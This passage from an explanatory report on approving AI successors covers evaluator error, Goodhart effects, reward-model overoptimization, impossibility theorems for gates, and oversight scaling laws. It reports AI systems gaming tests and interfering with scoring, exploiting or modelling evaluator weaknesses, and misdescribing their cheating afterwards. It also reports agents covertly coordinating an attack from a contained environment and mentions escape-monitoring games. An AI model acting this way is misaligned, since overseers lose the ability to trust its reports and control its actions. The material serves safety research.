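If the errors are normally distributed, a candidate that scores 10 most likely has both a high true score and a large error. With heavy-tailed errors, an extreme error alone is much more likely than that combination, so the high score is almost no evidence of the candidate's quality. The highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates has a true score of about 1.6 with normal errors and about 0.35 with heavy-tailed ones, and a longer search would lower the second figure further.

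Light-tailed errors are not enough if the size of the error depends on the true score. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the evaluator scores very good and very bad candidates perfectly but makes normally distributed errors on mediocre ones. The errors average zero at every true score, but nearly all the highest scores go to mediocre candidates with large positive errors, because exceptional candidates are rarer than those errors. However high the threshold, the accepted candidates are on average no more than one standard deviation better than the mean.

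### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target. MIRI distinguishes four ways this can happen, and each could affect a gate for successors.

| Kind | Why the measure fails | Example with successors |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure is the goal plus noise, and selection favours both | The winner of a short benchmark was partly lucky |
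| Causal | The measure goes together with the goal but does not produce it | Careful engineers write both reliable agents and long documentation, so the evaluator rewards documentation, and adding more of it doesn't make an agent reliable |
| Extremal | The relation holds for ordinary cases but breaks down at the extremes | Past agents did better when they planned longer, but the winner plans until its time runs out |
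| Adversarial | Another agent manipulates the measure | A candidate recognizes the evaluator's test cases and behaves differently on them |

The optimizer's curse is a case of regressional Goodhart, and a good prior removes the disappointment it causes. In principle, a prior could also correct for extremal Goodhart if it assigned the right probability to every way an unusual candidate might fail. MIRI doubts that anyone could trust a prior to do this, particularly for proposals that a search has optimized to look good under that same prior.

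MIRI adds that the four kinds tend to appear in the table's order as optimization gets stronger. A gate that worked well with a weak proposer may therefore be untested against the last two.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study extreme optimization of a fixed objective that scores outcomes. They compare two robots. One, controlled by an untrained neural network, falls over and lies there harmlessly. The other is superintelligent and maximizes an arbitrary function of what its camera sees, so it might rearrange the world into something useless to people. The danger comes from competence, because a clumsy agent cannot reach extreme outcomes. They prove that, under certain conditions, designers would need to supply an impractical amount of information to make such an objective safe for a very capable agent. Limiting the agent's capability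 by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

The argument applies to settings where almost every possible outcome is nearly worthless to people. That is plausible for a superintelligence acting on the whole world, but much less so for a search over patches in a sandbox. A frozen evaluator is still a fixed objective in the argument's sense, and a gate can limit optimization by limiting how strongly it selects for high scores.

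### Choosing at random from the top

A *quantilizer* limits selection by picking at random from the top-scoring fraction f of candidates. The candidates come from a source that its designers trust on average, such as patches from human engineers. If the evaluator's average error over the whole source is at most c, the expected overestimate of the chosen candidate is at most c/f. In the worst case, all the error falls on candidates in the top fraction, so their average error is 1/f times the average over the source.

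Suppose the source provides 1,000 patches, and the evaluator's predictions of their success rates are off by at most 0.1 percentage points on average, so the errors total at most 100 points. If all the error is overestimation of the ten highest scorers, picking one of those ten at random gives an expected overestimate of up to 10 points, which is c/f with f = 1%. Picking the single highest scorer could give an overestimate of 100 points, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. Designers who can tolerate an expected overestimate of 20 points can narrow the random choice to the top 0.1/20 = 0.5%, or five patches.

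Picking a random candidate from the top 1% instead of the winner sacrifices little value when errors are light-tailed. In the first example, with normal errors, such a candidate is worth about 1.9, compared with 2.3 for the winner. With the heavy-tailed errors above, it is worth more than the winner, about 0.6 compared with 0.35.

The bound is useful because it holds even when designers don't know which candidates the evaluator misjudges. But they still have to find a trustworthy source and estimate c, and the estimate may miss a rare, very large error. The best successors may also be ones that the trusted source rarely produces. MIRI points out that designers may be tempted to keep reducing f, because doing so will seem to improve performance right up to the point of failure.

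MIRI also objects that a quantilizing agent has no particular reason to build successors that quantilize. A successor that always takes the highest-scoring option would get a better score from the evaluator, so it may well be among the top candidates. Designers could guard against this by keeping the selection rule outside the code that successors may edit, but the quantilizer's own reasoning would not provide that protection.

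### Measuring overoptimization with a stand-in for people

Reward models provide the best measurements of what happens when a search optimizes a learned score too far. Developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then adjust a language model, called the policy, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Asking people to judge the results at every stage would be very expensive.

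In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of these to train proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

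They did this in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training gradually changes the policy itself. Gao and colleagues measured how far each method moved from the original policy by the *KL divergence*. For each answer, this takes the logarithm of how many times likelier the new policy is to give it than the old one, and it averages these logarithms over the new policy's answers. For best-of-n it equals

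*KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n*

which is 5.9 for 1,000 answers. With d = √KL, these two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

*Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)*

*Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)*

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. The gain grows with d at first, but the β term eventually outweighs the α term. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain in gold score peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers and would return to zero with about 200 billion. In reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000.

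If the proxy's only fault had been independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would have kept rising with the proxy score. Instead it fell, so there must be another cause. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to extremal failures. For instance, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They don't think their models could deliberately manipulate the proxy.

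Several other findings bear on the design of an evaluator:

- Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score reached a higher peak.
- With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models were barely better than chance. Going over the same data four times did not help, but four times as much data did.
- A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was similar.
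- Reinforcement learning used up far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, so KL cannot be used to compare how strongly the two methods optimize.

The policy-size result is mildly reassuring about stronger proposers, but it rests on only two sizes. A later paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on preferences. These methods have no separate reward model, so overoptimization does not require one.

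### Why staying close to the original is not enough

Developers often subtract a KL divergence penalty from the reward to keep the policy close to answers that the reward model can score reliably. In Gao's experiments, the penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at any given KL, and it had much the same effect as stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

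When errors are heavy-tailed, a KL penalty can fail completely. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies reach an arbitrarily high average score at almost no KL, with no gain in true value. With the t-distributed errors above, a policy that shifts 1% of its probability to answers with errors over 100 raises its average score by about 1.5, at a KL of about 0.08. Shifting 0.01% to answers with errors over 10,000 raises the score by the same amount, at a KL of about 0.002. With normal errors of the same standard deviation, that increase would require a KL of 0.38.

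Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores that one of them, Starling 7B, gave to 16,000 answers from a chat model looked roughly normal. They also searched for strings of text with very high scores. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would raise the average score by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of more than 13. This suggests light tails, although a stronger search might have found strings with higher scores. Their preferred explanation for Gao's results is that the proxy's errors depend on quality, so the answers it overrates most tend to be bad.

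### More labels and fresh labels

How far a search can usefully go depends on how much the evaluator has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove an upper limit on the gain in true reward:

*gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})*

Here K is the permitted KL divergence, M the number of labelled comparisons, σ the standard deviation of true rewards, and p the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further search cannot raise the limit. Because of the logarithm, each extra comparison also raises the data limit by less than the one before. If p = 1, increasing the comparisons from 1,000 to a million raises it only from 3.9σ to 5.4σ. For best-of-n, the number of answers worth searching grows at most in proportion to the number of comparisons.

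The proof assumes that the rewards of different answers are independent, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. Real reward models do generalize from one answer to another, so the experiments test a case that the theorem doesn't cover. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward grew roughly as √(ln M), which explained 95% to 99% of its variation. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted almost equally well, but M and √M fitted much worse.

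Developers can also collect new labels as the policy changes. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, did this for four rounds. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 prompts, a gold model labelled the answers, and the researchers trained a new proxy and optimized the policy against it. In the first round, the average gold score fell below zero once the KL passed about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high KL when each round restarted from the original policy. The gap between proxy and gold scores also narrowed, but most methods improved little after three rounds, and none eliminated overoptimization.

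Keeping the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample. With the smaller reward models, averaging the proxies from different rounds was no better than using the newest proxy. Recovery depended most on where each round started. Policies that restarted from the original model did best. Those that continued from the previous round could not recover from early overoptimization, and their average gold score was still no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds.

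In Wolf's experiments, continuing each round from the previous one was the least successful choice, contrary to a forecast by Gao and colleagues. They calculated that dividing a given distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model each time, would add βd ln k to the gold score, assuming that each round continues from the previous one and that α and β stay the same.

### From answers to successors

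| In the reward-model experiments | When approving successors |
|---|---|
| Policy | Proposer |
| Answer | Candidate |
| Proxy reward model | Evaluator |
| Gold reward model | True score |
| Labelled comparisons | Past candidates with known outcomes |
| KL divergence, or number of answers compared | Search effort |

This comparison suggests that as the proposer searches harder, the successors a gate approves will improve at first, then level off or get worse while the evaluator's scores keep rising. The leveling off or decline should come sooner when designers have few past successors with known outcomes. The comparison does not predict where the peak will be, because α and β came from a particular family of models doing a particular task.

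Search effort is harder to measure for successors because an edit to a program has no natural KL divergence. If a language model writes the patches, engineers can calculate how far that model has moved from its original version, but changing a single character in a patch can reverse an agent's goal. Gao and colleagues note that even in a policy, a well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot at a small KL. Counting candidates is more practical, but a proposer that sees the scores of earlier candidates and improves on the best ones optimizes much harder per candidate than one that submits 1,000 independent ideas.

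An accepted successor may also generate all later proposals, whereas choosing one answer in best-of-n sampling does not change how the policy writes the next. Wang, Dorchen and Jin illustrate the tension between utility and learning with a learner that separates two classes of points using a polynomial and may raise the polynomial's degree whenever that seems useful. Each increase may look like an improvement on the available data, but without a limit the learner can eventually fit too many patterns. They prove that learning remains possible exactly when the set of functions the agent can reach by modifying itself has limited complexity. Their proposed gate therefore requires a minimum gain on separate validation data and also caps complexity according to the amount of data, a limit that scoring the candidate alone would not enforce.

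Wolf's most robust option, restarting from the original policy, is also awkward for a self-improving agent because it discards the improvements along with the errors. A search that archives older versions can at least return to one from before the scores diverged from the true results.

All of these experiments probably miss some sources of error. The gold model is also a reward model, so it may share mistakes with the proxies, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot capture mismatches between people's labels and what they want. The label for a successor has the same weakness if it records good performance in the first month when the goal was good performance over ten years.

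### Why reused test sets held up

There is also evidence that heavy selection does less harm than the theory might suggest. For years, machine learning researchers compared new image classifiers on the same few test sets and published the ones that scored best. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the classifiers stayed in nearly the same order, and gains on the old images corresponded to even larger gains on the new ones. If the gains had come from lucky selection, they should have shrunk. The researchers concluded that accuracy fell probably because the new images were slightly harder.

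*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) examined more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle. Entrants could repeatedly check their scores on one part of the test data, while the organizers used a hidden part for the final ranking. The two scores generally agreed, with little sign of substantial overfitting.

The size of the test sets explains much of this. If a classifier is right 90% of the time, its accuracy on 10,000 images has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, so the luckiest of 1,000 equally good classifiers would score only about 1 point above its true accuracy. Luck matters much more for coding agents on a 60-task benchmark. If each agent solves 55% of tasks on average, the standard deviation is 6.4 points, and the luckiest of 1,000 equally good agents would score about 21 points above its true average.

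Shared errors also reduce how much the chosen option is overestimated. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good alternatives whose estimates are each too high or too low by the same amount, with equal probability. The chosen estimate is too high 75% of the time if the errors are independent, but only half the time if they always agree, in which case the average overestimate is zero. Image classifiers tend to fail on the same difficult pictures, so their scores on one test set rise and fall together.

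These results are encouraging for gates that run candidates on many held-out tasks, because a test set's error is mostly sampling noise, which shrinks as the number of tasks grows. They are less reassuring about a learned evaluator, whose error on a particular candidate comes from what it learned and is repeated when the candidate is scored again. Where candidates can safely run, a gate can use the evaluator to draw up a shortlist, then decide by running the shortlisted candidates on fresh tasks.

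## Proposers that model the evaluator

A proposer can benefit from an evaluator's errors without knowing about them. In best-of-n sampling, this happens only because the answer with the highest score is chosen, which favors overrated answers. In reinforcement learning, the scores also change the language model, so it gives overrated answers more often even if it has no information about why they score well. A more capable proposer could work out what the evaluator tends to approve and design a candidate to match.

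Suppose an evaluator gives top marks to one kind of bad candidate, which at first makes up one in 1,000 of the proposer's ideas:

| Proposer | Why it submits the overrated kind | Chance that it does |
|---|---|---|
| Writes 100 candidates independently | Luck | 10% that the 100 include at least one |
| Learns from the scores, with ten rounds that each double the odds of this kind | Training reinforces whatever scored well | 51% for each new candidate |
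| Knows about the flaw and wants approval | It chooses to | Nearly 100% for its first candidate |

Comparing fewer candidates helps against the first proposer, and stopping training early or collecting fresh labels helps against the second. None of these measures helps against the third, which needs only one submission.

### Wanting the score instead of the result

Alex Turner and Garrett Baker argued in 2022 that nobody should build an AI system whose goal is a high score from an evaluator. Their example is a system for producing diamonds, and the argument has five steps:

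1. Designers build an evaluator that predicts how many diamonds a plan would produce, and train a proposer to find plans that score highly.
2. The training works, so the proposer cares about the score and nothing else.
3. The evaluator makes mistakes. Among all the plans a proposer could describe, some produce few diamonds but score higher than any plan that produces many.
4. A capable enough proposer can find such plans.
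5. It will therefore submit one, because nothing in its goal counts against doing so.

Turner and Baker call this *grader optimization*. It makes the optimizer's curse much worse, because the proposer now has a reason to look for the evaluator's errors.

The argument applies even if the proposer tampers with nothing. Scoring predicted outcomes with today's evaluator therefore does not answer it, because the proposer still has an incentive to look for outcomes that this evaluator overrates.

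Turner and Baker compare two ways a mother could get her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard (the "value-child") or about doing what she would judge to be hard work (the "evaluation-child"). At first, the two children behave alike. Then the evaluation-child realizes that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and that she unconsciously prefers plans that keep her son near the teacher, so he works a little less and spends more time around the gym. If he became superintelligent, he might discover a meaningless scribble that made his model of his mother return a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The value-child has no reason to search for any of this, because he cares about the work itself.

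The value-child can still make mistakes. One reader suggested that the child might read about neurosurgery and ask a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hardworking. Turner agreed that this could happen, but said the value-child wants to avoid such errors, whereas the evaluation-child seeks them out.

Step 3 is the most open to dispute. Turner personally estimated a probability of about 95% that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against an equally intelligent proposer, and about 90% even if the evaluator is somewhat smarter. The step is false for some simple evaluators, such as one that gives a score of 1 to a single harmless plan and 0 to everything else. Turner accepts this, but such an evaluator can only approve what its designers have already thought of, and people want a more capable successor so that it can come up with ideas they would not have had.

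### Attempts to repair the design

Designers could make the evaluator smarter as the proposer gets smarter, on the theory that judging a plan is easier than inventing one. Turner and Baker reply that judging stops being easier once the proposer designs its plans around the evaluator's weaknesses. They doubt that a human-level evaluator could withstand a human-level proposer, and see no reason for the evaluator to fare better when both are more intelligent.

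Another repair is *satisficing*, accepting any plan that scores above a threshold instead of only the best. Turner and Baker answer that most plans above a high threshold may still be dangerous, and that if scores cannot exceed 1, many bad plans may share the top score with the good ones.

One objection to quantilizing, which means choosing at random from the top-scoring fraction of plans, is that designers would have to find a suitable source of plans and a suitable fraction. If the source is every possible plan with equal probability, there may be no fraction in which most plans are good. The objection is weaker for a gate whose candidates come from human engineers, because they are a reasonable source. It is much stronger if the candidates come from the proposer that designers are worried about.

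To penalize a proposer for thinking about the evaluator's weaknesses, designers would need to read the proposer's reasoning reliably. The detector they used for this would also be a second evaluator, with its own errors.

Turner and Baker do not object to using an evaluator during training to produce a system that cares about diamonds directly. Their argument therefore applies to a gate only if the proposer aims to win approval. A program that makes random edits has no such aim. A language model that is rewarded for each accepted patch might come to care about acceptance or about writing good patches, and its record of accepted patches could look the same either way.

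### Shah's reply

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, agrees that such a proposer could exploit the evaluator but doubts that instilling values directly is any safer. He argues that any very capable system selects strongly among plans, so the outcome can be bad whenever it selects for something slightly wrong. For example, a mother who tries to raise a value-child might get one who values challenges, enrols in increasingly hard courses and gets worse grades. Similarly, trainers who mistake a picture of diamonds for real diamonds will reward the picture, and the system may learn to value pictures.

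Turner answered that values do not have to be perfect to produce good results. Shah replied that evaluators don't have to be perfect either. An evaluator only has to be good enough that the proposer cannot exploit its remaining errors.

Another participant in the exchange argued that using an evaluator requires designers both to give the proposer the right motive and to make the evaluator impossible to fool, whereas instilling values directly requires only the right motive. Shah thinks both tasks depend on judging the system's plans accurately. Trainers who can't do this will reward the wrong plans and instil the wrong values, while trainers who can do it already have a robust evaluator. He concedes that the argument is loose, because an 80% solution might be enough to instil a value, while a proposer that looks for errors might require a solution that is more than 99% complete.

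This concession matters for a frozen evaluator because a gate has to withstand whatever later and more capable proposers submit, whereas an evaluator used during training has to judge only what the system comes up with at that stage. Shah answers that a good evaluator would see both the plan and the reasoning behind it, and would refuse any plan that makes the AI much more intelligent without improving the evaluator to match. A frozen evaluator could refuse such plans, but because it cannot improve, it would eventually have to stop approving more capable successors.

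Even with direct values, a gate is still necessary, because somebody has to decide whether a proposed successor has the intended values. A capable proposer could try to influence that judgement too.

### A candidate that does the opposite

Both sides of that exchange treat the evaluator's errors as something better design could reduce. Moser and colleagues prove that some errors are unavoidable for any automatic gate that has to handle every possible program. No such gate that always reaches a verdict can be both sound (accepting only strict improvements) and complete (accepting all of them).

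Their first theorem uses a very simple true score. J(p) is 1 if program p outputs 1 when it runs on the input 0, and J(p) is 0 if it outputs anything else or never stops. The proof goes like this:

1. Let the current agent p be a program that outputs 0, so J(p) = 0.
2. Take any gate V that always stops with a verdict.
3. Construct a candidate q that runs V on the pair (p, q), then outputs 0 if the verdict is "accept" and 1 if it is "reject".

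| Verdict on q | Output of q | J(q) | The gate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 0 | It accepted a candidate that is no improvement, so it is not sound |
| Reject | 1 | 1 | It rejected an improvement, so it is not complete |

In step 3, q has to refer to its own code, which Kleene's recursion theorem makes possible. For any mechanical recipe f that turns one program into another, there is a program q that behaves like f(q). In this case, f takes a program e and writes a new program that runs V(p, e) and outputs the opposite of the verdict, which is 1 if V rejects and 0 if V accepts. Because V always stops, q always stops too.

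The same proof works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour, as long as one possible behaviour scores higher than another. Examples are expected reward in a game and the success rate on a benchmark.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this theorem is close to Rice's theorem, which says that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behavior has a given property, unless that property holds for all programs or for none. Their proof adds an explicit candidate that uses the gate's own verdict to make the gate fail.

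The theorem does not require any gate to make a false approval. A gate that rejects q misses only a contrived improvement, which may be a small loss in exchange for staying sound.

### Searching, flipping coins and keeping secrets

Moser and colleagues' second theorem also rules out a search procedure that can read the proposer's code, always stops, and, for every proposer, returns some improvement if the proposer's list contains one. This holds even though the procedure does not have to judge every candidate. The proof uses a list that starts with a special candidate q, followed only by copies of the current agent p. When q runs, it computes which candidate the search returns for this list, then outputs 0 if that candidate is q and 1 otherwise.

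If the search returns q, q is not an improvement. If it returns nothing, q is an improvement that the search missed. If it returns p, it has returned the current agent, which can't be an improvement on itself.

Random verdicts do not help either. Suppose a gate flips coins, accepts every improvement with a probability of at least 2/3 and accepts anything else with a probability of at most 1/3. If it always stops, it can use only finitely many sequences of coin flips for a given pair of programs. An ordinary program can try them all and calculate the exact probability of acceptance. For example, if a gate flips three coins and accepts on six of the eight possible sequences, the probability is 75%. A gate that accepts whenever this probability is at least 1/2 would be sound and complete without any randomness, which the first theorem rules out.

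A gate with memory can change its standards after each verdict. But in any one state it behaves like a gate without memory, so each state has a candidate that defeats it.

Hiding the gate is more useful than the theorem implies. A candidate that defeats the gate still exists, so the gate is still not sound and complete. But a proposer that cannot see the gate's code cannot construct this candidate by following the proof, and the flaw does no harm if nobody finds it. Moser and colleagues warn that the proposer can gradually learn about the gate by querying it, observing which candidates it accepts or reading the reviewer's comments. Designers can slow this by returning only a verdict, which reveals at most one bit, instead of a detailed score.

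Secrecy also depends on keeping agents inside the environment meant to contain them. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents communicated and collaborated before they attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from a supposedly secure internal environment in July 2026.

The theorems do not cover a gate that consults a person, because Moser and colleagues do not model a person as a program that always stops with a verdict. This limit does not show whether people judge such candidates well.

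### What time limits and proofs can guarantee

Ordinary engineering limits avoid the impossibility. Let the bounded score J_T(p) be 1 if p outputs 1 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. The third theorem gives a search procedure that considers at most B proposals, with a fixed time limit for generating each one. It runs each candidate for up to T steps and returns the first whose bounded score is higher than the current agent's. The procedure always stops, and any candidate it returns improves the bounded score. If every proposal arrives in time and at least one of the first B is an improvement, the procedure finds one. With T at one million and B at 1,000, running the candidates takes at most about a billion steps.

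The contrary candidate no longer works because it would have to run the whole search itself. The search runs candidates for up to T steps each, so it takes more than T steps in total. The contrary candidate therefore runs out of time, and its bounded score is 0.

The guarantee covers only J_T. A candidate that behaves well for T steps passes even if it then does something terrible, and one that needs T + 1 steps to reach the right answer fails. Moser and colleagues also show that every update in a series can raise the bounded score while the true score falls.

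The procedure extends to agents that interact with an environment only if designers know the exact probability of every observation and limit the agent's computation at each step. The search may also be far too slow, since with ten possible observations at each of 20 steps, it might have to consider 10²⁰ histories. A learned evaluator would be much faster because it predicts the result instead of calculating it, but even the guarantee about the bounded score would no longer hold.

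A gate that accepts only candidates with a valid proof is sound if its proof system proves only truths. It must miss some improvements, because a computer can list everything the gate would accept by going through all possible proofs, but no computer can list all the true improvements. For example, if the current agent runs forever on the input 0, any candidate that outputs 1 is an improvement, but no amount of running the agent will confirm that it never stops. The gate must in fact miss infinitely many improvements, because if it missed only finitely many, adding those to the list would complete it.

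### What the worst case leaves open

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, proves a similar result about safety. No algorithm can tell in every case whether a system with a safety certificate will still be safe after it next modifies itself. He argues that having a second general system supervise the first does not help, because the same problem applies to the supervisor. He concludes that an algorithm can issue lasting certificates only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing.

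That conclusion is too strong if it means that nobody could verify a particular self-modifying system. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop, yet programmers regularly prove that particular programs do. Engineers could similarly restrict an agent to modifications they know how to prove safe. They would miss some improvements but would not need a method that works for all programs.

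Moser and colleagues are more cautious about their own theorems, which concern guarantees for every candidate and every proposer. The theorems do not imply that self-improvement is impossible or that useful gates cannot exist, and they do not establish how often a real proposer would submit a candidate on which the gate fails. If the proposer has no feedback from the gate and no way to model it, the construction does not apply, although ordinary errors and the optimizer's curse remain.

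These ordinary errors are probably the larger problem for a learned evaluator. An evaluator that failed only on programs containing a copy of its own code would be better than any in use, and designers could reject those programs.

### Letting a self-interested proposer search

Economists have studied proposers who want approval for whatever suits them best. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) considers a principal who cannot search for solutions herself, such as a regulator waiting for companies to propose the terms of a merger. An agent draws n candidates at random and proposes one. Each candidate has a value x to the principal and a possibly unrelated value y to the agent. The principal sees only the proposed candidate and can accept or reject it.

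If the evaluator accepts anything, the agent proposes the candidate it values most, which may be nearly worthless to her. Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that she can do much better by announcing a threshold θ and accepting any proposal worth at least θ to her. With a suitable θ, she gets on average at least half of what she would get by seeing all n candidates and picking her favourite. This holds however much the agent's preferences conflict with hers.

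The proof comes from work on *prophet inequalities*, which concern a gambler who sees prizes one at a time and must take or lose each one before seeing the next. The agent proposes its favourite among the candidates that pass, just as a gambler with a fixed threshold takes the first prize that passes. Let θ be the median value of the best of the n candidates, and suppose ties never occur:

1. Half the time, at least one candidate passes. The agent then proposes one that passes, so the principal gets at least θ. This contributes at least θ/2 to her average.
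2. Now take any single candidate. At least half the time, none of the others passes. If this one does, the agent has nothing else to propose, and the principal gets everything the candidate is worth above θ.
3. These amounts above θ therefore add at least half of the best candidate's expected excess over θ.
4. Together, the two contributions come to at least half of the best candidate's expected value.

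In the next table, the agent draws ten candidates whose values to the principal are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The best of the ten is worth 90.9 on average.

| Threshold | Chance that a candidate passes | Principal's average if the agent's preferences are unrelated to hers | Principal's average if the agent always proposes the worst that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50 | 9 |
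| 70 | 97% | 83 | 76 |
| 93.3 (the median of the best) | 50% | 48 | 48 |

Here a threshold of 70 does much better than the median rule, but the median rule guarantees half of the best expected value for every distribution. If the two sets of preferences are unrelated and there are no ties, another threshold guarantees 63%. A principal who can also see the agent's gain can get nearly 75% when n is large by demanding more from proposals that benefit the agent more.

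By announcing which proposals she will accept and receiving a single one, the principal can get any outcome that a more complicated exchange of messages would give her. *Delegated Stochastic Probing* (2020) extends the approach to a broader class of search problems, in which the searcher learns an option's value only by checking it.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The principal can see the true value of the proposed candidate.
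- She knows how many candidates the agent draws and how their values are distributed, so that she can set the threshold.
- The candidates are independent random draws. The agent can choose among them but cannot design one.
- If she rejects the proposal, things stay as they are, and the agent never prefers this to getting a proposal accepted.

A learned evaluator violates the first assumption because it has only a prediction of each candidate's value. Still, if its score were never off by more than c for any possible candidate, the principal would get at least half of the best expected value minus 1.5c. The accepted candidate may be worth c less than its score, and errors may also lower the best available score by c, which reduces her guarantee by another 0.5c. In the table's example, errors of up to 5 points would reduce the guarantee from 45 to 38.

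However, c has to cover the evaluator's worst error on anything the proposer might submit. Turner and Baker doubt that designers can keep this error small, and a proposer that designs its own candidates can search for it. Designers who can measure results accurately therefore do not need a proposer that shares their goals, but if the evaluator is badly wrong about some candidate, even a high threshold may not protect them.

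### Overseers and stronger opponents

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) used four games to measure how well language models could oversee other models that were trying to defeat them. In Mafia, a group has to identify a secret opponent through discussion. In the other three, a judge hears a debate, a reviewer looks for a deliberate flaw in a program, or a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story. They gave each model an Elo rating in each role and compared those ratings with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers.

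At an Elo gap of 400 points, the stronger player should win about 91% of the time. The last column gives the estimated success of *nested* oversight at that gap in general ability. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks the next.

| Game | How the overseer changes with general ability | How the opponent changes | Oversight success |
|---|---|---|---|
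| Mafia | Improves | Improves less steeply | 13.5% |
| Debate | Improves | Hardly changes | 51.7% |
| Flaw in a program | Improves slightly | Improves steeply | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | Improves | Hardly changes | 9.4% |

The programming game most resembles a gate that reads patches, and its result is worrying. But the stronger models won more often because they more often produced a working flaw, which is a matter of general competence. They were no better at hiding a working flaw from the reviewer.

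Smaller steps can help, but every step has to succeed. Suppose the overseer has a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, and that both improve at the same rate. The target system is 400 points more capable than the first overseer. By Engels's formula, checking the target directly succeeds 50% of the time. With one intermediate model, each check succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With three intermediate models, each check succeeds 85% of the time, but all four succeed only 52% of the time.

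The games involved role-play and models such as GPT-4o, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The more lasting finding is that the effect of a capability gap depends heavily on the task. Designers may be able to choose a form of oversight in which greater ability helps the judge more than the proposer.

### How often agents cheat

An agent can exploit a flawed test without being told to cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, is a public record of safety tests. It includes the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that cheating includes interfering with the scoring, crossing a forbidden boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose.

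The first column of figures below gives some of the measured cheating rates. The other two give the chance that at least one of several independent runs involves cheating, if each run has the average rate.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating | At least one in 10 runs | At least one in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8% | 55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 34% | 98% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 57% | over 99% |
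| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | over 99% | over 99% |

The lowest rates are encouraging for a gate that evaluates one proposal at a time, but less so for one that picks the highest scorer out of 100, because a run that cheats successfully may well score highest. A low average can also include a serious weakness in one scenario. A model that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would average 0.8%.

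These rates do not show whether an agent was modelling the evaluator or had just learned a habit that earned rewards in training. The habit may be dangerous too. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions an Anthropic study from August in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

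The UK AI Security Institute also looked for cheating, using a language model to read the full record of each test run, including the agent's reasoning, and flag actions that broke the rules. Because this monitor may miss some cheating, the institute treats its figures as lower bounds. All five leading models in its cybersecurity tests cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When researchers asked the models about their actions afterwards, the models described them as wrong less than half the time, so a gate should not rely on a proposer's own account of its work.

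## How errors add up over many successors

Even a very reliable gate will probably make a mistake if it approves enough successors. If each approval has the same chance q of being false and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false approval in n is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ:

| Chance that each approval is false | 10 approvals | 30 approvals | 1,000 approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
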